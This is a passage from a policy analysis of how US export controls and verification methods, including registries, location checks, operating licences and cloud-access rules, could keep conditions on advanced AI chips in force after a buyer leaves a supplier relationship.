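The operator also signed a statement. In the version published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a validated end user agrees to use the items it receives only for authorised purposes, keep records and admit American officials for on-site reviews. The on-site reviews were the closest that American chip rules came to the inspection clause in arms sales.

BIS abolished the data-centre version of the programme in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. The promise about use applied to items "received under" the authorisation, so an operator that had received chips this way could still be bound by it. The right to inspect is more doubtful, because it existed to check compliance with the conditions of an authorisation that no longer exists, and an operator could refuse a visit on that ground.

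#### H200-class sales to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. President Trump had announced the change in December 2025, with the US government to receive a 25 per cent fee in exchange, according to JD Supra.

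The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. For each product, it can send China no more than half the computing power it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could send China up to 300,000. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

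Other certifications concern what happens after delivery:

- The chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and the military and intelligence users will not get remote access either.
- The exporter gives BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A customer that rents out computing power will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to a user the licence application did not disclose, or without BIS's authorisation.

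The last certification is a condition on a derived product, and it took effect while the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights was still in the regulations but unenforced. It applies only if the buyer or end user rents out computing power, so a Chinese company that uses all its H200s for its own models does not have to give it. It is unclear whether a cloud company that published its weights for anyone to download would be passing them to undisclosed users.

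None of the certifications has an end date, but the exporter makes them and relies on its Chinese customer for much of the information. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, yet the rule does not require the customer to admit American inspectors. If Nvidia stopped selling to a customer, it would lose its main way to find out whether the customer was still keeping its commitments. BIS could punish Nvidia for a false certification, but it would have far less power over the customer.

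The rule is stricter for Chinese companies' operations abroad than for those in China. An application to ship H200s from the United States to a Beijing company's data centre in China gets case-by-case review, but an application to ship the same chips to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of refusal.

#### Data centres in other countries

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres applies even if the holder of the chips has made no promise. According to Jones Day, a supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need a licence if it later provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. This notice makes it harder for the recipient to claim it did not know about the requirement. But notice is not consent, and a government that rejects American jurisdiction over goods abroad could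 say that its companies never agreed to the rule.

Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence, which by a simple count runs to 17 February 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns of "future export restrictions" for those that continue without a licence. An operator that plans to expand therefore has good reason to comply, but one that already has all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese customers without a licence.

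BIS also maintains that its rules have prohibited these services since October 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2023 it restricted exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not mention rented computing power, and many companies assumed that renting was legal. An operator that bought chips in 2024 on that assumption may now learn that it was breaking the rules all along. The terms could change again, since BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

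The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if someone reports the shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must do this, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes monthly reports by the recipients.

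The American AI Exports Program, created by executive order in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, software and AI models to foreign buyers. The order requires the packages to comply with export controls, so chips sold through the programme are still subject to BIS's conditions.

#### The Gulf deals

In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a country group that includes Japan and South Korea (Hawkins 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). Most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced AI chips, but those on an approved list do not. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; eight American technology companies and their subsidiaries; and the Emirati companies G42 and Core42.

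The two Emirati companies have approval for 270 days. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To stay on the list, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval, for which BIS will consider their compliance record. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls this application process undefined.

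If G42's or Core42's approval lapses, suppliers will need a licence to send that company additional advanced chips. The chips it already has will remain in its data centres, still subject to American rules on resale. A short approval therefore gives BIS regular chances to demand better behaviour, but its leverage each time is limited to the value of the next delivery.

BIS also cited the Emirati government's commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* reports that the approvals are linked to a framework the two countries signed in May 2025, under which the Emirates reaffirmed that it would match its investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States. That investment gives the United States some leverage, because American courts can reach the money. But the public descriptions of these commitments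 are too general to show whether any would bind the Emirates after the framework ended.

Less is public about the conditions for Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would allow G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Unlike American nuclear cooperation agreements, these requirements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether American officials may visit Humain's data centres, how long the requirements last or what would happen to the chips if the licence lapsed.

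### Keeping ownership of the chips

A supplier that doubts a buyer's promises can lease the chips instead of selling them, or an American company can own the data centre and sell computing power from it. A supplier that keeps ownership does not need a survival clause, because when a lease ends the chips still belong to the lessor and the customer must return them. Under the British and Euratom nuclear agreements, by contrast, the United States would have to pay for what it took back.

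BIS already favours American owners, both on the Emirati list and in the exemption for the five countries with a high risk of diversion. Microsoft has assets and executives in the United States, so BIS can enforce its rules against the company there. Microsoft would have the same duties under American law even if the Emirates abandoned every agreement with Washington.

The weakness of retaining title is that the host state controls the territory. In 2022 Western sanctions forced aircraft lessors to cancel their leases with Russian airlines. Russia let the airlines register the aircraft there and keep flying them, and more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft stayed in the country. The lessors still had title, which helped them claim on their insurance and negotiate payments from the Russian side, but few got their aircraft back.

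The owner of seized chips could be in a worse position than the owner of a seized airliner. The airliner risks repossession whenever it lands abroad, so it is useful mainly on domestic routes, but a chip can do all its work without leaving the building. The chip owner's best protection may be to have its own engineers run the data centre, because they can shut it down or leave, and the host country would need time to replace them. This would offer little protection in a country with experienced operators of its own.

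Ownership is more effective against quiet breaches. A company that buys 10,000 chips can sell a few hundred to a dealer and falsify its records. If an American company owns and runs the site, its own staff would have to take part in the diversion or fail to notice it. The host government would probably have to take the chips openly to divert them, and the United States would know at once that it needed to respond.

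Leasing does not solve the problem of derived products. A supplier that takes back leased reactor fuel also recovers the plutonium in it, but a customer that returns leased chips can keep the models it trained on them. A lease could require the customer to delete the model weights, but the supplier could hardly prove that the customer had done so.

Leasing also has drawbacks for the customer, who depends on a foreign owner for equipment it may use in hospitals, banks or government offices. The owner's government may order the chips switched off in a dispute unrelated to AI. Governments that want "sovereign" computing power, meaning power that no foreign state can withdraw, are therefore likely to insist on buying.

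### Chips in exchange for safety commitments

Under some proposals, suppliers would sell chips in return for promises about AI safety, much as nuclear suppliers sold reactors in return for promises not to build bombs. Cullen O'Keefe makes this comparison explicit in his essay *Chips for Peace* (2024). He proposes that the United States and its allies use their dominance of the advanced chip supply to build a group of states. Members would commit to regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop states outside the group from undercutting these efforts.

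Members have a reason to stay as long as they want more chips, but none of the three commitments is attached to the chips they already have. A state could therefore stock up and then leave, as it could under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Its membership would still have been useful, because the group would have had safety rules in force during that time. But its commitments would end just when the other members had the most reason to want them.

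The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and let a party withdraw after giving notice. During the notice period, the party would have to work with the others to certify that it would be unable to develop dangerous AI after it left. This certification would take place while the party still had treaty duties and inspectors were still in the country.

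This is stronger than a promise to sign a new inspection agreement later, but it places a heavy burden on a state that is leaving because it no longer accepts the limits. To satisfy the others, the state might have to give up or disable most of its chips. A government willing to do that would have little reason to leave, and one that wanted to train a forbidden model would probably refuse. If it did, the practical value of the notice period would be to warn everyone else.

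### A lasting clause for chips

In plain words, a clause for chips modelled on the lasting safeguards guarantee in Section 123(a)(1) might read:

> The recipient government guarantees that the agreed limits on use and resale, and the agreed inspections, will apply to every supplied chip for as long as that chip is in its territory or under its control. This guarantee continues even if either government ends or suspends the rest of this agreement.

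Nuclear export conditions cover both the supplied equipment and material produced with it. For AI chips, a separate promise about model weights would be safer than a single promise covering both, because a dispute over the weights would then not affect the obligations on the chips.

If a country accepted this clause, bought 50,000 chips in 2027 and left the agreement in 2030, the limits on use and resale would continue in law. The inspections would be workable only if their rules also survived, including who may enter, how much notice inspectors must give and which records they may see. The drafters would need to list those rules among the surviving terms, as the British nuclear agreement does. They would also need to list a right to take back the chips, which that agreement does not.

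#### Who holds the right

No international agency does for chips what the IAEA does for nuclear material, so the recipient would owe its promise directly to the supplier governments, perhaps those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If all four had to agree before anyone could demand an inspection, the recipient could block one by winning over a single government. If each had a veto over resale, the recipient would need four approvals to sell a used server.

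Dividing the powers would avoid both problems. Any supplier could demand an inspection, while one named government would decide on resale. That government should not be able to release the recipient from the whole clause without the other suppliers' agreement, because one supplier's view of a buyer can change quickly, as American policy towards the Emirates did. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and would be reluctant to sign a treaty with it, so it might have to hold its rights through a separate arrangement or rely on the United States.

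#### What ends the duty

The duty should end for a chip that the recipient returns, destroys in front of an inspector, or passes on with consent to a holder that accepts the same terms. It is harder to decide when a chip is too old to matter. The nuclear exception for unusable material would not apply, because an outdated chip still works.

It would be better to end the duty when the recipient's whole stock of supplied chips falls below an agreed total, and to raise that total as computing power becomes cheaper. Releasing each chip once it falls well behind the newest models would be simple, but many old chips together can still provide a lot of computing power. BIS measures computing power in units called total processing performance. The Nvidia A100, introduced in 2020, scores about 5,000, less than a third of the H100's score. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide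 restricted companies with more than 12 million units, which takes about 2,400 A100s. A country with 10,000 A100s would have more than four times that amount.

#### Why a recipient would sign

Protection from changes in American policy would be a better reason for a buyer's government to accept a permanent clause than access to the best chips, which buyers can often get now without one. BIS can add conditions to chips that a company has already paid for, as it did in November 2026, and G42 cannot be sure of its status beyond April 2027. In return for a permanent clause, the supplier governments could promise not to impose further conditions on delivered chips except in listed emergencies. A bank lending for a data centre would value that promise, and so might a government planning to use the data centre for public services.

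The clause would give the United States the recipient government's agreement that the duty is valid and its promise to let inspectors in, neither of which US regulations can provide. In return, the United States would have to give up some freedom. It might reasonably question this, since its own regulations already apply to the chips wherever they go.

The clause would appeal most to countries that expect to keep buying American chips. A government that wanted the option to stop would probably ask for a fixed term or buy some of its chips from China. A term of five or six years from delivery might be an acceptable compromise, since the recipient would not have to make a permanent promise about equipment it expected to replace.

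## Monitoring chips after the supplier relationship ends

Suppose the country that bought 50,000 chips in 2027 leaves the agreement in 2030 and sends the inspectors home. The lasting clause still limits what it may do with the chips. The suppliers now have to find out whether the country has resold them or is using them to train a forbidden model, and most ways of checking need the country's help.

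### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. It would work like the American database of obligations on uranium, except that the holder could not substitute another chip of the same type. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no such registry. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), BIS's records show how many chips a customer has received over time but not how many it still has.

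With a good registry, an inspector does not have to check every chip. If 1 per cent of a fleet is missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Small diversions are much harder to find. If the holder has sold ten chips out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has only about a 26 per cent chance of including one of them, and the inspector would need to check about 2,600 chips to reach 95 per cent.

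These figures hold only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegations, the men set out non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. An inspector should therefore switch on some of the machines and verify the chips' identities using their built-in digital keys.

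Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch chips back from another country. The owner could borrow spares during the check and would get the original chips back afterwards. Inspectors would not have to travel, but the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a counterfeit.

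None of this works once the country refuses to take part. A private buyer can also vanish. Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smugglers often import chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, and the company then disappears.

The supplier can use its last version of the registry to show which chips the holder had at the time of exit. Unlike uranium that a plant has mixed, a chip can still be identified by its serial number. If customs officers later seize one of the holder's chips in another country, that number can reveal a breach without anyone entering the country that left.

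### Measuring distance by signal delay

A supplier can also check a chip's location from abroad by timing the chip's replies. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer installed and sends back the signed number. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents the holder from replaying an old reply.

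Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sends a query, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the chip's location to the area where their circles overlap.

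The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design note, proposes tightening the estimate by first measuring the delays between landmarks. Each landmark would then query the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply. Because the tighter estimate relies on a curve that fits about 95 per cent of the measurements, rather than on a physical limit, it will sometimes put a chip in the wrong place. The note therefore recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

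Adding delay can make a chip look farther away but not nearer. This protects against the simplest tricks, since a smuggler wants a chip in China to look as if it were still in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a well-equipped adversary might shorten the apparent distance with faster connections or take control of a landmark.

#### Accuracy and cost

The trials cited in *Location Verification for AI Chips* achieved an accuracy of about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. They tested general internet methods rather than fleets of AI chips. Developers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100, but Avellar and Grunewald call that version rudimentary. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts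 the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

Delay measurements that locate a chip to within 100 kilometres can show whether it is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, but even an error of 32 kilometres is too large to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using additional network evidence for chips near a border. Delay measurements cannot show who is renting a chip remotely.

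The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They consider the method possible within about a year, while in 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years.

#### What a missing reply proves

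A valid reply shows that a device with the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment. A missing reply shows much less, because the chip may be broken, in storage, behind a firewall or on its way to a smuggler. The number of chips that fail to reply is more informative than any single missing reply. According to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia AI chips (GPUs) replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 50,000 would need about 19 replacements a month. If 500 stopped replying in one month, BIS would have good reason to send an inspector.

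When a country leaves the supplier relationship, it can block the monitoring messages and stop all 50,000 chips from responding at once. The supplier knows that monitoring has ended and where each chip last responded, but not whether anyone has moved it since. A clause that outlasts the relationship should therefore require the country to keep the chips connected and responding. A failure to respond would then be a breach in itself, and the supplier would not have to prove that a chip had moved.

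The check also fails if the holder copies a chip's secret key to another device. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences that affect how they run. They tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s in 480 runs of about three seconds each and could match a run to the right chip with up to 100 per cent accuracy. They acknowledge that some chips occasionally gave quite different results from one run to the next. A trial of 24 chips is also too small to show how often two chips would look alike in a fleet of 50,000. The holder would still have to run the test, so fingerprinting would make monitoring harder to fake but would not keep it going after the supplier relationship ends.

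#### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia already offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that sends Nvidia data about the customer's GPUs, but the program cannot change how they work. Nvidia says the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also sign measurements of their configuration, which a separate Nvidia service checks. The older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and the H200s that BIS may license for China, cannot provide this signed evidence through Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia planned to use the delay in communicating with its servers to verify a chip's location, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

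Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, outside the United States. Nvidia also said that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would continue to check products at customers' sites. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date and no total number of GPUs in use. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported no penalties for customers that fail to comply.

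Customers have good reason to keep the monitoring program running while they wait for their next delivery. After they stop buying from Nvidia, they can remove the program, and Nvidia cannot use it to disable the chips, according to TechSpot.

### Chips that stop without a new permission

Under a time-limited operating licence, the manufacturer would build into each chip, before export, a way to recognise permissions signed by a licensing authority. Each permission would apply to a specific chip and last until a set date or until the chip had done a set amount of computation. If the chip reached that limit without receiving a new permission, it would slow down or stop.

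A holder can defeat location checks by refusing to answer, but a licensed chip stops working if the holder refuses to cooperate. The supplier can disable chips, including stolen ones, by withholding the next permission, and it needs no inspectors in the country to do so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that if someone diverted a batch of chips, the authority could switch off the signal they needed, which would also discourage diversion.

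The licence period determines how much computing a departing country could still do. It might renew all its licences the day before announcing its exit. If they lasted 90 days, 50,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 further operations at the H100 speed used earlier, more than the training threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. One-week licences would reduce this to about 1.2 × 10^25, but a fault in the licensing service that lasted more than a week could then shut down the computers of every hospital and bank that used the chips.

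#### Keys, tampering and coercion

Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue permissions for every chip that accepted it, and a country planning to leave would have a reason to try. Whoever holds the chips could also attack them directly, perhaps by restoring older software that lacks the licence check. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but it is probably too weak, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so a reliable licence might need new chips. In that case, a supplier could not add one to the chips a country already has.

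Buyers would also worry about coercion, as they would with leased chips.

Four supplier governments could share the power to renew the chips' permission to run. If all four had to sign each renewal, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, a departing country could keep its chips running with the support of just one of the four. Requiring two signatures would be a reasonable compromise, because no government could shut down the chips or keep them running on its own.

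A location check can also control a licence. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that a chip could slow down or deactivate itself after failing checks, but only once testing has shown that the system is accurate and secure. Such a chip would stop after an exit for the same reason as any other licensed chip, and it would also stop if a network fault kept an honest owner from answering a check.

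### Checking what chips compute

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. If an agreement forbids training large models but allows customers to run existing ones, the supplier needs to tell the two uses apart. One method is for the developer to save records of a training run at intervals, so that an inspector can repeat a few randomly chosen steps and check that the results match. Another is to have the chip sign a log of its work.

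The first method depends on the developer declaring every run, and the second on the chip producing a log that nobody can falsify. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the reliability of such evidence and the cost of checking large clusters as unsolved problems. Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler check for the near term, in which auditors look at how much computing power cloud providers allocate to each customer. This can show that a customer has enough capacity for a large training run, but not how the customer used that capacity.

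Trials of workload verification are still small. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test on two servers of H100s. The test would check claims a developer might make to an inspector, such as that a cluster had only run existing models. An independent team would try to defeat the checks, and the company promises to publish even bad results. Those results would be useful evidence, but they would come from only sixteen chips. All these methods also need access to the chips or their logs, so they would stop at exit along with the inspections.

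A limit on networking could last longer. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while many smaller jobs do not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that suppliers could sell chips with restricted networking to countries they would not trust with ordinary ones. This resembles the nuclear suppliers' request that an enrichment plant be physically unable to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. A limit that the manufacturer built into the hardware would need no renewed permission and would continue after the supplier relationship ended. It would also make the chips less useful from the first day, including for permitted work.

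#### Guarantee hardware

The most ambitious proposal is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would place a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a casing designed to detect or resist tampering. The processor would check the chip's computations against agreed rules and block any that are forbidden. A government could then rely on the hardware instead of the chip holder's promises.

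According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could add location checks to working FlexHEG hardware in less than a year, and a strong version of the hardware would make those checks unnecessary. But FlexHEG is still a proposal. An agreement signed in 2026 could require it in future deliveries but could not rely on it for chips already installed.

### The Chip Security Act

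Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make some of this monitoring compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century.

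A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the commerce secretary a year to require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It allows several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- delay measurements from a trusted landmark
- any other method the secretary considers reliable enough.

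The exporter would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and user, a registry that BIS now lacks. Eastland describes the version for the defence bill similarly, as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The draft requires protection before a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already in use abroad would not be covered until it changed hands or crossed a border. Each of the three named methods also needs continuing access to the chip or its site. The law would help the United States notice secret diversion by a customer that still wants to trade, but would provide little information about a country that had openly ended the relationship.

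#### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that a hidden way into a chip would eventually help hackers and damage trust in American technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator raised the same fear when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking in exported chips.

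Supporters reply that the bill demands none of these things. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. That overstates the text it quotes, which says only that the bill does not direct the secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. That wording does not prevent a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. But the supporters' main point is sound, since neither an audit nor a signed reply to a landmark gives anyone control over the chip. Customers can also inspect the code of the program that Nvidia asks them to install.

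The kill-switch objection is much stronger against operating licences, because a chip that stops without the supplier's permission does have a kill switch. That is also why a licence would still work after the supplier relationship ends. A buyer that accepts monitoring may reasonably refuse a licence, and the supplier then has to decide whether to sell with monitoring alone.

The chip industry also objected on practical grounds. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's decision to require its own tool has weakened that argument, at least for newer chips. The article's stronger argument is that such controls can push buyers toward foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress put American satellites under the same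 export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts. The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Some buyers may therefore already have an alternative, and an off switch in American chips would give them more reason to choose it.

### How long old chips matter

If staff replaced 0.45 per cent of the chips each year, about 98 per cent of the country's 50,000 chips would still work after five years. Harder use might wear them out faster. In 2024 Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If Meta had lost a chip each time, about 6 per cent would have failed in a year, and about 73 per cent would still work after five years.

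Newer chips reduce the value of the survivors. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the end of 2024, scores about 36,000 on the BIS measure of computing power, roughly seven times as much as the A100 of 2020. That is an increase of about 55 per cent a year. If it continued, the original 50,000 chips would compare with new ones as follows:

| Years after delivery | Chips still working | Equivalent number of new chips |
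|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41,500 to 49,300 | 11,000 to 13,000 |
| 5 | 36,700 to 48,900 | 4,100 to 5,500 |
| 8 | 30,500 to 48,200 | 900 to 1,400 |

Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, and they may replace chips sooner if newer ones do more work with the same electricity. A country that could no longer buy new chips would have reason to keep its old ones until they failed. The failure rate is therefore a better guide than commercial practice to how long a departing country could use its chips.

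A five-year condition would cover the period when the chips were most competitive. But after eight years, even 30,500 H100-class chips, the lower estimate, would provide about forty times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule starts to apply. Better training methods might also let the country train a more capable model on the same chips than it could have in 2027. A fixed term would suit a supplier that mainly wanted to keep its lead over the recipient, but a limit on the recipient's total stock would better suit one that feared any model above a certain level of ability.

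## What can outlast cloud access

A supplier that keeps its chips and rents out their use avoids much of the monitoring problem, because it never has to look for hardware in a country that has expelled inspectors. It runs the machines itself and can close the customer's account within minutes. It therefore needs no promise about how the customer will use the machines after the relationship ends, and lasting conditions matter only for what the customer has already taken away.

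### What the customer keeps

Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days and trains a model with a trillion weights. At the H100 speed used earlier, the chips perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. The trained model takes up two terabytes, which the company can download in under half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. If the provider closes the account the next day, the company cannot train another model there, but it can still run the first one on any suitable chips it can find.

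The company also keeps the model's outputs and any training data it prepared. No supplier can take back what the company's engineers have learned about how to keep a large training run going when chips fail and which settings waste a week of work.

A customer that rents access to a finished model keeps less. The developer runs the model and sends back only answers, so the customer never receives the weights. When access ends, the customer still has the answers it saved, and if it saved enough, it may be able to use them to distil a model of its own.

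### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows who opened the account, who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure power use, storage, traffic between chips and data leaving the data centre. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and periodically saves very large files, while demand for a service that answers the public's questions usually varies with the time of day. If a long run ends and two terabytes then leave the data centre, the customer has probably downloaded a model, though the file could be a dataset.

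The provider cannot learn from these measurements what the model is for. A model for designing medicines and one for designing toxins could produce similar bills and traffic. To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the customer's data, which the contract may forbid and encryption may prevent. The named customer may also be working for someone else. A company that rents out a finished model can see more, because questions normally reach the model in readable form, but the company may have promised not to keep them.

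#### Records after exit

Once access ends, the provider can observe nothing new, so its old records become the main evidence. In the example, the provider could use the bill to calculate an upper limit on what the customer could have trained, but not to prove that the customer had trained a model. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, so 10,000 of them could perform no more than about 5 × 10^25 in 60 days. If the customer later had a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, it must have done most of the training elsewhere.

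Detailed logs of chip use are better evidence than bills, but they are bulky and a provider may delete them within months. American export rules generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, but those records would not necessarily include such logs. A supplier government that expects to need the logs should specify which ones the provider must keep and for how long, and should require a copy outside the recipient's country.

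### American law on remote access

The provider can end access at any time, but a government needs legal authority over the service to make it do so. According to WilmerHale, BIS advised for years that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

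The November 2026 rule gets around the difficulty by regulating the chips, and BIS now applies two tests to their use. The new one is the threshold of about 750 H100s for companies based in China or other restricted countries. Under an older rule, as BIS now reads it, exporters need a licence if such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. A Beijing company renting 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s would meet only the new test, while one renting all 600 H100s at a smaller site would meet only the older test. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has adopted a similar limit and told customers it would not sell to those renting more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

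The new threshold measures capacity at one time, not total work, so a company that stayed just below it for a year could still perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, nearly half as many as in the 60-day example. Splitting the work between connected sites would not avoid the threshold, because BIS adds together data centres that share computing work. Hiring an intermediary might not avoid it either. Holland & Knight explain that the rule also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it, though a data centre may not know whom its customer is working for.

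#### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule also does not appear to cover a foreign customer that rents chips in Virginia, because it applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad. The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, wherever the item is, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten American security or foreign policy. BIS could then penalise both the customer and the provider.

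The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If the Senate does not do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Part of its purpose may survive in the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had cleared that act for the annual defence bill, Eastland reported.

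#### Identifying customers

The duty to identify cloud customers is mostly indirect. Under the November rule, a company that ships chips to a foreign data centre must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, Holland & Knight say that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use, while the National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Either way, the data centre has a strong reason to answer while it is waiting for chips, and less reason afterwards.

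For H200-class sales to China, the rule in the Federal Register requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Efforts to impose a direct duty on American cloud companies have made less progress. A January 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to require these companies to verify the identities of foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have required them to report foreign customers' large training runs, but it had not finalised the rule two years later.

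### Who controls the machines at exit

"Cloud access" can describe three arrangements that leave the supplier in very different positions when the relationship ends.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can do at exit | What the recipient may keep | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in the supplier's country | Close the account | Downloaded files | The supplier |
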